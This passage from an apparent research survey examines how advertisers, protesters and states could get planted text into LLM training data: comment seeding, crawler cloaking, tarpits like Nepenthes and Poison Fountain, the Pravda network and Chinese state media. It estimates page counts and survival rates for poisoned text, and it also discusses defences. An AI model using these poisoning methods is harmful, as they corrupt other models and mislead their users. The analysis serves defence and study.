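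Quality filters also differ in how they treat comments. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by format, and comment sections and forums made up 8.3% of it. The DCLM project's filter raised that share to 12.4%, whereas FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, cut it to 4.4%. Dolma 3's quality classifier was trained largely on the same kinds of examples as DCLM's, so it may favour comments more than most filters do.

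### What changes for someone who owns the site

The mattress maker can put its claims in the main text of its own pages, where extraction is much less likely to remove them. The table compares this with posting comments. The 100% for extraction in the last two rows and the 50% for filtering are assumptions.

| Where the text goes | Attacker can place it | Extraction keeps it | Page passes the filters | Pages needed for 250 copies |
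|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on random pages | 3.4% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 190,000 |
| Comments on pages that accept them | 100% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 6,300 |
| Main text of the site's own pages, if they are of average quality | 100% | 100% | 5.5% | 4,500 |
| Main text of the site's own pages, if half pass | 100% | 100% | 50% | 500 |

All four rows count only pages that a crawler has already fetched. CCBot fetched about 65 pages per domain in August 2026, so at that average an attacker would need about 70 domains to get 4,500 pages fetched. Comments don't require the attacker to run any domains, because the attacker can spread them over thousands of sites that CCBot already visits. Comments are also harder to block. A dataset builder can drop the mattress maker's domains, but dropping every site where somebody praised the mattress would also remove a lot of legitimate text.

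Cloaking mainly helps a planted claim get past the filters that select training text. Product pages made up 11.5% of the text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, but only 2.8% of what the DCLM filter selected. An ordinary shop page is therefore a poor place to plant a claim. With cloaking, the mattress maker could send crawlers a long, informative article about back pain and still show customers a page with prices and a buy button.

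The company could also publish that article openly on a blog, and the filters would treat it the same way. Hiding the article is useful only if it would embarrass the company, or if a regulator or rival might object to it.

### Why ordinary advertisements do not get in

A news page with programmatic advertising first loads with empty ad slots. A script then runs an automated auction among advertisers and loads the winning ad into a slot, usually inside a frame that holds a separate document from the advertiser's side. CCBot doesn't run scripts, so it saves the page with the slots empty.

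Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Almost 93% were empty boxes, most of the others contained advertising code that the researchers could not classify, and none of the slots contained a text advertisement.

A crawler that runs scripts collects hardly any more advertising text. When the researchers opened 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser, most of the advertising slots filled. In about three-quarters of them, the advertisement was in a frame from another site, which browsers keep separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% of slots had text in the page itself, but advertisers had written none of it. Two-thirds of these slots showed topic links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to display, and the rest contained stray pieces of code.

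The mattress maker could therefore buy millions of banner advertisements without adding a word to a training set built this way. The study did not cover advertising that publishers put into the page themselves, such as sponsored articles. A crawler receives a sponsored article in the same HTML as the rest of the page, so the article is about as likely to be included as any other on the site. The same applies to advertisements that a publisher's server writes into pages for AI agents, as long as a training crawler also receives them.

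### What happens when a model rewrites the page

Many developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. *It's All Training* (2026) names MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among the developers whose releases rely on some form of rephrasing. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text in the data for one model family.

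Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text would survive paraphrasing. They split poisoned pages into paragraphs of up to 225 words and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one brand or other entity was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with 1.2% for a backdoor's gibberish and 6.7% for the trigger for harmful answers.

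Rewriting is therefore a good defence against the backdoors in this test but a weak one against advertising, because a faithful paraphrase keeps a page's claims. If a developer trains only on one rewritten version of each page, an advertiser who needed comments on 6,300 pages would now need them on about 9,700. If the developer makes two versions of each page, a claim planted on a page appears 1.3 times on average, so rewriting could increase the number of copies. Deduplication might not remove the extra copies, since their wording differs.

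A planted claim is much less likely to spread when a poisoned model writes text from scratch. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found planted content in less than 0.1% of such text, because few of the prompts were about the poisoned topic.

### How much the claims changed the models

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that favoured one company in each of three pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. Their design was similar to that of Zhang and colleagues. One planted text contained the question of whether Citroen was better than Renault for rough roads and the answer that Citroen's cars were more stable and comfortable on uneven ground.

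The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to competing answers and counted how often it preferred the planted side. Clean models of the smallest and largest sizes did so between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points planted text added, averaged over the three pairs:

| Share of training tokens planted | 65 million, before tuning | 65 million, after tuning | 1.3 billion, before tuning | 1.3 billion, after tuning |
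|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the largest model was much more sensitive than the smallest to a low dose of planted text. After tuning, the effect on the largest model was only 2 to 3 points, and increasing the dose a hundredfold barely changed it. The shifts in the 709-million-parameter model were also irregular, at 1.5, 2.7 and 0.9 points as the dose rose. This unevenness suggests that the remaining effect is close to the noise in the experiment. Even if the effect is real, a shift of 2.6 points would change the model's preference in only about one comparison in 40.

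The table also uses a format that no ordinary commenter would choose. The planted texts looked like transcripts of a chatbot, with labels for the user and the assistant, and a filter could easily catch them. The researchers tried two plainer formats at the 0.1% dose:

| Format of the planted text | 1.3 billion, before tuning | 1.3 billion, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for user and assistant | +19.0 | +2.6 |
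| "Q" and "A" labels | +19.3 | +2.2 |
| No labels | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Text without labels initially worked as well as the other formats, but lost its whole effect after instruction tuning. One possible reason is that text laid out as questions and answers resembles the conversations used in tuning, so the model retains more of what it learned from that text. However, in the smallest model the unlabelled text kept the largest effect after tuning, at 9 points, so format can't be the whole explanation.

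Unlabelled text is the closest of the three to a real comment, but even it contained a question about the brands and its answer. A customer's comment would more likely just praise the mattress. The developers of Arcee's Trinity models had some web pages rewritten as question-and-answer pairs, which could help the mattress maker if a plain comment were rewritten that way. None of these studies tested whether this would make the comment more influential.

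### What these doses would mean for a real training set

At commercial scale, even the lowest dose in the experiment, 0.001% of training tokens, would require millions of comments. Dolma 3's training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, so that dose would be about 59 million tokens. At about 70 tokens per comment, the attacker would need roughly 850,000 comments in the finished data. At the measured extraction and filtering rates, that means posting on about 21 million pages. A crawl the size of Common Crawl's in August 2026 would have about 73 million pages open to comments, so the attacker would have to reach more than a quarter of them.

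The real requirement could be far lower for a brand with little competing text. *Layer of Truth* supports this. False versions of a fact changed few of the model's beliefs when they made up 10% of the versions in continued pretraining, but many more at 50%. Graf and colleagues likewise expect smaller languages to be easier targets because they have less competing text. This matters more to a government spreading propaganda in such a language than to a company selling products in English.

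### What later training does to brand preferences

Graf and colleagues stopped after instruction tuning, but developers often continue with preference optimisation, which teaches a model which of two answers is better. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that this stage can change brand recommendations. He first asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend one and say which they would pick. The most common answer changed in 26 categories, including running shoes, where it went from Nike to Brooks.

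Parikh then traced these choices through the training of three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When a model had to choose from a short list, instruction tuning mostly left its preference unchanged. Preference optimisation moved it towards the commonly recommended brand by 11 to 24 points, even though the training data hardly mentioned these brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for one of the models, Parikh's search found only three in which the better answer named the commonly recommended brand.

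He suspects that the models that judged the answers passed on their own brand preferences. In the one case with a single judge, the trained model moved 8 points towards the brands that judge favoured, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14 points.

These results are partly at odds with the sharp drop in planted preferences during instruction tuning. Parikh's models were larger, and their preferences probably came from a wide variety of text instead of one repeated claim. The two studies also measured preferences differently, so their percentage points are not directly comparable. Still, preference optimisation could easily raise or lower a preference by more than the 2 or 3 points that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model.

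Pretraining still determines which brands a model can recommend. Parikh tested one model that had received only pretraining. Given the words "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. Given the start of a sentence about a well-known browser instead, it named Chrome in 10. Comments that recommend a little-known mattress might similarly add it to the brands a model can suggest when somebody asks for advice, even if later training determines whether the model suggests it first.

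### Keeping planted comments out

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments before extracting a page's text, or filter them more strictly. Resiliparse, the extraction program they used, already has a setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content, according to its *HTML2Text* documentation. Developers can also name page elements to skip. Removing all discussion would lose a lot of text, since it made up an eighth of what the DCLM filter selected, but a developer could drop the comments under articles and keep dedicated forums.

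A second proposal is to give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. This would reduce the influence of many planted comments, but it would also penalise every honest blog with an open comment form.

Developers could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion. They would have to do this before deduplication. Dolma 3's builders kept only the most recent of several nearly identical documents, so a page with a new comment could replace the clean copy needed for the comparison. The same rule can also remove a poisoned copy, if a later crawl captured the page after a moderator deleted the comment.

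Website operators can require accounts, limit how fast people post and remove repetitive comments. WordPress ran on 79% of the pages in the sample that accepted comments without an account, so changing its default settings could close many of them to such comments. That would greatly hinder an attacker who posts at random. But one who looks for open pages would still find about 18,000 that run on other software in this small sample alone, almost three times the 6,300 pages in the backdoor estimate.

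These measures would do little against a mattress maker that alters its own site. The planted paragraph is in the main text, and the company doesn't need a comment form to add it. Comparing crawls could reveal a paragraph added to an old page, but honest companies edit their pages too. If the site has sent crawlers the paragraph since their first visit, the comparison won't reveal it.

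## Tarpits and Poison Fountain: generated text served to crawlers

Some website owners with nothing to sell already send AI crawlers text that people never see, to protect their servers, waste AI companies' resources or damage the companies' models. Researchers have traced some of the text from these tools into Common Crawl and a single page of it into a training dataset, which gives a rough indication of how far crawler-only text can spread.

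### Mazes for crawlers

A tarpit serves a crawler an endless maze of generated pages. In January 2025 a programmer using the name Aaron B released one called Nepenthes, after a genus of pitcher plants. Its pages load slowly, and each contains random links to more such pages. The text comes from a Markov chain, a program that records how often each word follows another in some source text, then picks each next word at random in similar proportions. The result reads smoothly for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole.

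Aaron B suggested two uses for the maze, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. A site can hide its real addresses among fake ones, so that a crawler is unlikely to find the real content. An owner with bandwidth to spare can also run the maze only to waste the crawler's time. Aaron B called the program partly an artwork, made out of anger that the internet had evolved into "a money extraction panopticon".

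Gergely Nagy, a developer in Hungary who runs his own servers, wrote Iocaine because crawlers were overloading them. He named it after the undetectable poison in *The Princess Bride*. Iocaine checks every request to a site. It shows people the real page and gives suspected bots a page of garbage at the same address, which makes it a cloaking tool. Nagy considers it a bug if a person sees the garbage.

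Nagy first tried sending bots error messages, but some came back in greater numbers and better disguised, he told the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Bots that received garbage behaved better. The garbage also helps him recognise bots later, because the links in his maze contain a string that appears nowhere else. Any visitor who requests one of those links must have got it from the maze, even if the visitor looks like an ordinary browser. During the interview his server was handling about 260 requests a second, 99% of them from trapped bots. The project page for iocaine says it costs "next to nothing" to run and urges other site owners to make AI poisoning the norm.

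Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for many sites, offers its customers a milder version. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes hidden links that lead suspected scrapers into AI-written pages. Cloudflare aims to waste the scrapers' resources and to identify them, since no person would follow four such links in a row. It keeps the pages factual to avoid spreading misinformation, and it shows verified crawlers the ordinary site.

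### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is meant to damage the models themselves. Its website cites warnings about machine intelligence by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", *Futurism* reported in January 2026. An anonymous insider told *The Register* that the project's members work for major American AI companies, and described the project as a weapon against a technology that regulation can no longer stop.

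A participating site forwards crawlers' requests to the Poison Fountain service, which each time generates new text containing false facts or new code containing logic errors. The developer can change what every participating site serves without the owners doing anything, and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

These figures come from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the CISPA research centre in Germany. This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who planted preferences for printers. The study also found that one developer had written more than half the posts in the project's Reddit forum, so Poison Fountain may depend on far fewer people than its publicity suggests.

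### What Common Crawl stored

The CISPA team searched Reddit for endpoints, meaning public web addresses where these tools serve their output. They found eight that people had disclosed, then downloaded every page that Common Crawl had stored from them in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. Three endpoints had generated text in the archive:

| Endpoint | Times CCBot stored a page | Distinct documents |
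|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

If all six crawls were about as large as the one in August 2026, these documents made up roughly one page in 23 million. The researchers also checked two sites that nobody had disclosed on Reddit, both run by Iocaine's developer, and found another 4,353 distinct documents. Even with those included, the share is only about one page in 2.6 million.

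These counts leave out unannounced deployments, which are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues tried to find distinctive phrases in 2,000 Poison Fountain responses that they could search for elsewhere. Each error they had confirmed by hand appeared in only one response. The phrases that did recur were ordinary ones, such as software licences and real names, which would also appear on unrelated pages.

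Five endpoints left no generated text in the archive. One blocked AI crawlers, and another sent only rate-limit messages. A third used JavaScript to display its text, so Common Crawl stored the page without that text. A fourth served ordinary blog posts. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, which was the only Poison Fountain deployment in the study run by someone other than the developer.

All three endpoints in the table belong to the people who built the tools. Their sites have had more publicity than an ordinary participant's, which may have helped CCBot find them. The study is therefore good evidence that generated text can get into Common Crawl, but it does not show that the protest has put text there from many websites.

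Some participants may be keeping CCBot away themselves. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds hidden links to poisoned pages but by default uses robots.txt to tell crawlers not to fetch them. CCBot obeys robots.txt, so it would skip those pages, and only crawlers that ignore the file would fetch them. This default suits someone who wants to punish such crawlers, but the mattress maker would want every training crawler to fetch its pages.

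### One page in FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tools' output in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. FineWeb's latest pages date from June 2025, before CCBot had stored anything from the other two endpoints, so they could search only for Nepenthes output.

CCBot stored 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in four crawls during 2025. Two of those crawls accounted for 36 of the pages. The researchers scanned the FineWeb documents from these two crawls and found one of the 36 pages. It contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. The time recorded in FineWeb matches Common Crawl's record to the second, so this was certainly the page CCBot fetched.

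The two crawls contributed more than 443 million documents to FineWeb, so one page of nonsense among them can hardly affect a model. Finding it is more useful as a check on the researchers' copy of FineWeb's pipeline, which kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages. At that rate, about one of 36 pages would be expected to get through. A single page is too little to confirm the rate, but it shows that text from a tarpit can end up in a released dataset.

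### How much text survived each pipeline

The researchers rebuilt four public pipelines and ran the tools' output through them. Three of these select web text: FineWeb's, the one behind an older dataset called C4, and the DCLM project's. The table gives the share of documents that each one kept, with ordinary pages for comparison:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
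| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, English pages only | 33.2% | 46.8% | not given |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Compared with ordinary English web pages, Poison Fountain text passed FineWeb's filters much less often and C4's slightly more often. It passed both more often than ordinary pages in all languages combined, but most of those pages failed because they were not in English. DCLM's pipeline accepted only 0.1% of Poison Fountain text, which is not evidence that it detected false content, because it rejected nearly everything, including almost 99% of documents that FineWeb had already accepted.

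Iocaine and Nepenthes did badly for different reasons. The Iocaine pages in the test had titles and links but no article, so there was little text to keep. Nepenthes pages do contain paragraphs, and each pipeline removed most of them at a different stage. Nonsense doesn't always fail, however. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the archived pages from the blogger's tarpit, and C4's kept 63.6%, because of how the pages were laid out.

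The fourth pipeline, StarCoder2's, selects computer code. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one. Another protest tool, Slopinator, already does this automatically.

### Why the filters miss false statements

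Three researchers read 322 documents from Poison Fountain and found at least one defect in 68.0% of them. In one piece of code, two instructions were swapped, so the program saved a blank whenever there was something to save. A news item about a baseball game named a nonexistent team, the Fort Worth Astros.

Filtering barely changed the proportion of bad code. Before StarCoder2's pipeline, 66.5% of the code documents had defects, compared with 65.2% of those it kept. Of the 27 text documents that passed FineWeb's filters, 23 were bad. This is a higher proportion than before filtering, but the sample is too small to show that filtering raised it.

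This is to be expected from tests of a document's language, length and repetition. Replacing a real baseball team's name with an invented one changes none of these, and neither does changing "this mattress relieves back pain" to "this mattress worsens back pain". A filter would need information from outside the page to tell which mattress claim is true.

Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed failed a single rule about the form of its words. Most of this text imitates technical documentation, and FineWeb's pipeline removed genuine documentation even more often. The pipeline was therefore rejecting a type of writing, and a false article in a more ordinary style would not have been removed for this reason.

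Classifiers trained to recognise good writing did no better. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb documents. DCLM's classifier, applied without the rest of its pipeline, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages.

Perplexity, which measures how hard text is to predict, gives a similar result. Poison Fountain text had a median perplexity of 31, lower than FineWeb's 42. A filter that removes hard-to-predict text can catch nonsense generated by a Markov chain but will tend to keep fluent text that is false.

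Zhang and colleagues also tested examples from three published poisoning attacks, pairing each with a clean version of the same document. Across all the pipelines and filters, survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

A developer could ask a language model to check each document for errors. The researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human readers, and three of them found about the right overall defect rate but flagged the wrong documents. The best model scored 0.57 for agreement with the human labels, while the human readers scored 0.92 with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The six did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. Running a language model over billions of pages would also cost far more than applying the simple rules.

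### What the AI companies' own crawlers fetched

Outsiders can't inspect what the AI companies' crawlers store, but website owners can at least count their visits. Dan Silvers built a site for a company that doesn't exist and filled it with a practically endless supply of generated pages. He published a valid robots.txt file and did nothing to block or slow down crawlers. In five months the site served a billion requests, as Silvers (2026), in *Feeding the Crawlers*, told an internet engineering meeting:

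| Crawler | Requests |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's, for its Qwen models | 247.6 million |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 150.7 million |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 63.1 million |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 million |
| Meta's ExternalAgent | 32.6 million |
| Applebot | 29.7 million |

Silvers lists 9,274 requests from "OpenAI ChatGPT", presumably ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer users' questions. GPTBot fetched about 16,000 pages for each of those requests. Few people ask questions that would lead an assistant to a fictitious company, but a training crawler will follow links for as long as its operator lets it.

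A new site can attract the same attention within hours. *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes how the search consultant Metehan Yesilyurt used a cheap OpenAI model to write pages of statistics, which he put on a new domain. GPTBot made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. Googlebot made 11, and no other site linked to the domain, according to Growth Memo. Yesilyurt confirmed that the GPTBot requests came from OpenAI by checking their network addresses against the company's published list. The homepage carried a notice that the site was AI-generated, which he hid from GPTBot in case OpenAI used it to discount the content.

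Neither experiment shows that any company trained on the pages. Fetching a page takes few resources, and a company can discard it before training. A site that generates a billion pages is also easy to spot, and a developer could exclude the whole domain with one line in a blocklist.

### What carries over to a company with something to sell

The mattress maker would have an easier time than the protesters at most stages. It doesn't need a maze, because its site already has genuine pages and links from other sites. A maze also wouldn't get many more pages into Common Crawl. CCBot stored about 85 Nepenthes pages per crawl, not far above the average of 65 per domain, even though the maze can generate pages endlessly.

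The company's text would also be fluent and on topic, so the survival rates for ordinary English pages, 33.2% under FineWeb and 46.8% under C4, are a better guide to its chances than the tarpits' low rates. An honest article about back pain and a copy with one false sentence about the mattress should pass at nearly the same rate. Zhang and colleagues did not test any commercial pipelines.

Even a filter that checked facts might let the praise through. It could use a reference work to check whether the Fort Worth Astros exist, but "the best mattress for back pain" is partly a matter of opinion.

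Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the protest tools' output, so there is no evidence from these tools about whether the praise would change a model's answers. Poison Fountain would be a poor example for an advertiser to follow in any case. Each of its confirmed errors appeared only once in the sample, so a model has little chance to learn any particular falsehood, and 14 documents are far too few to make a model generally worse. The mattress maker would instead repeat one claim on many pages, and the poisoning experiments suggest that the effect would depend on how much other text there was about mattresses.

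Repetition would make the company easier to trace than Poison Fountain, because every planted page has to name the mattress. Anyone can search a public dataset such as FineWeb for that name and compare the stored pages with the ones people see, but they would first have to suspect the company. Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI developers watch online communities for disclosed endpoints, which is how they found all three of theirs. A mattress maker would have good reason not to disclose its endpoint, unlike protesters who want others to join in.

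## The Pravda network and state media in training data

A government can try to influence language models by openly publishing huge amounts of text that crawlers can collect. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. It shows people and crawlers the same pages, so any effect it has on models is evidence about mass publication, not cloaking. The evidence is stronger for ordinary state media, which make up a large part of the web in some languages and have probably changed how models describe governments.

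### What the Pravda network publishes

The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, according to EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation. A year later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites. About 40 are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The operators republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing themselves.

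The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, also investigated the network in early 2025. According to Ridl, a website about Russian politics, the group estimated that the network published about three million articles a year and found that it had almost no genuine visitors or social media followers. The group concluded that the operators were writing for AI systems instead of people, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

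The lack of readers is only indirect evidence of this aim. Russian propagandists often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and they might publish millions of unread pages for the same reason.

The network's output is large enough to matter if it reaches a training set. At 400 tokens per article, three million articles would contain 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.02% of a training mix the size of Dolma 3's. That is 20 times the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' brand experiment. But the articles cover many subjects in many languages, and crawlers probably miss most of them. If CCBot fetched its average of 65 pages from each of 150 domains, it would store about 10,000 pages per crawl, or 4% of what the network publishes in a month. The number could be lower because some of the network's editions are subdomains of a single domain and share its crawl limit. Deduplication would remove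 many of the copied articles, though translations would probably survive.

### Deliberate seeding or a lack of reliable pages

In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the Pravda network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the network as a deliberate attempt to corrupt AI systems. It contrasts the network with the Russian operation Storm-1516, whose stories reach chatbots after passing through many other sites.

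In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation, arguing that chatbots cite the network mainly in data voids, where they have little else to use. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

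For their own test, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025. They asked each question four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, always in English, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Another measure was whether the answer cited a Pravda site:

| Questions | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
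| 3 about widely debunked claims | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard | Whether President Zelensky banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 about details found only in Pravda stories | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation. But about a third of them treated the site as one side among conflicting reports, and only one identified a Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

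Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have led chatbots to cite Pravda on every kind of question, whereas they cited it only on obscure ones. This argument is weaker than it looks because planted text should work best where little other text competes with it, so grooming should also produce more citations on obscure questions.

Citations are also poor evidence of what a model learned in training. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet it never cited Pravda. It may have learned those claims in training, found them on other sites or made them up, and the test cannot show which. The researchers call the study preliminary and say they cannot rule out that the models invented claims.

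The two explanations can both be true, because a scarcity of reliable pages can explain why a chatbot uses a Pravda article, and deliberate seeding may explain why the article was available. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets data voids, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the same subject. However, a network that republishes everything will still fill some voids by accident.

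### Larger tests in 2026

The largest test so far suggests that both sides have paid too much attention to the Pravda network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's centre for strategic communications in Riga, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Answers in Russian cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

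The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most were to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly, which is evidence against the claim that the network had flooded the assistants' sources. A shortage of reliable pages does not easily explain the hostile citations either, because they appeared most often on well-documented topics. The researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources in each language. Hostile citations did not increase as the election approached. Russian-language answers about Sweden's election also had a high rate of hostile citations, 20.9%.

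An answer can cite a state-linked source and still be accurate. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual, although the assistants rarely labelled sources as state-linked. Two smaller tests also counted citations. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages and found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of the answers. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four questions to each of five chatbots and found Russian-funded or pro-Kremlin sources in the answers of four of them.

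*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, an October 2026 report from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), found far more repetition. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of another 128. These rates are not directly comparable with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, because GDI built its questions from known data voids and counted an answer as repetition even if it attributed the claim to Russia or went on to doubt it.

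One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. In eight answers, Mistral sometimes stated the capture as fact and sometimes said there was no evidence for it. Across all the questions, Mistral presented a claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all their answers.

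GDI also gave Claude's search a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. Yet a similar number of answers agreed with the claim in both conditions, 10 in one and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that exclusion is useless, but it suggests that removing known propaganda sites may leave the same claims available elsewhere.

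The Latvian and GDI tests mainly measure retrieval. The Latvian researchers counted the sources that assistants cited, and GDI asked about events as recent as July 2026, which the models had probably not learned about in training.

### What Chinese state media did to models

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about training. They examined training data, ran an experiment and then tested commercial models. They began with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

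They compared these articles with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. The comparison looked for shared sequences of five words. In simplified form, if one document has a different sequences, the other has b, and they share s, then

similarity = s / √(a × b)

A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two documents with 500 sequences each would have to share at least 100 to match, which is very unlikely unless one copied the other or both copied the same source.

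About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a blocklist of official sites would miss most of this text. A propagandist whose wording spreads to other people's websites gets the same advantage as someone who plants comments on thousands of sites.

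Waight and colleagues then gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on the state's wording. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates.

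To find out whether such text changes answers, the team took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen relatively little Chinese. They gave copies of it further training on one of three collections:

- newspaper articles that followed government scripts
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the same topics and dates
- other Chinese web pages chosen at random

All the copies then received ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered almost 80% of questions about China's government more favourably than the original when asked in Chinese. The other collections also made its answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

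Publishing 6,400 web pages would probably not have this effect on a commercial model, because the further training used only the chosen articles, with no competing text, and came after the model's original pretraining. The 80% figure also measures how often answers moved in the government's favour, not how far. Still, the slant survived post-training in a model about twice the size of the largest that Zhang and colleagues used to study brand preferences. It may have survived because the post-training was in English, while the effect was strongest in Chinese.

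### Signs of the same influence in commercial models

If Chinese state media had influenced commercial models in this way, the models should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For subjects unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. When another model judged the answers, the figures were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions.

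Waight and colleagues then tested 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing found the same pattern in current models, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

This correlation cannot show that state articles caused the difference. Censorship also removes criticism from the web, and people in different countries may write about their governments differently for other reasons. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but together the studies make a strong case that state control of the media influences models through training. They are much weaker evidence that a government could do this on purpose, because the researchers think the influence so far has been unintentional.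 The influence also depended on directing a country's newspapers for years, which an ordinary company cannot do.

### Languages with few other pages

State media can supply a much larger share of the available text in a small language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, a different team from the Li and colleagues who compared extraction programs, searched FineWeb and its multilingual version, FineWeb-2. They extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they separated outlets with independent editors from outlets that a government controls. The last column below multiplies their two figures:

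| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
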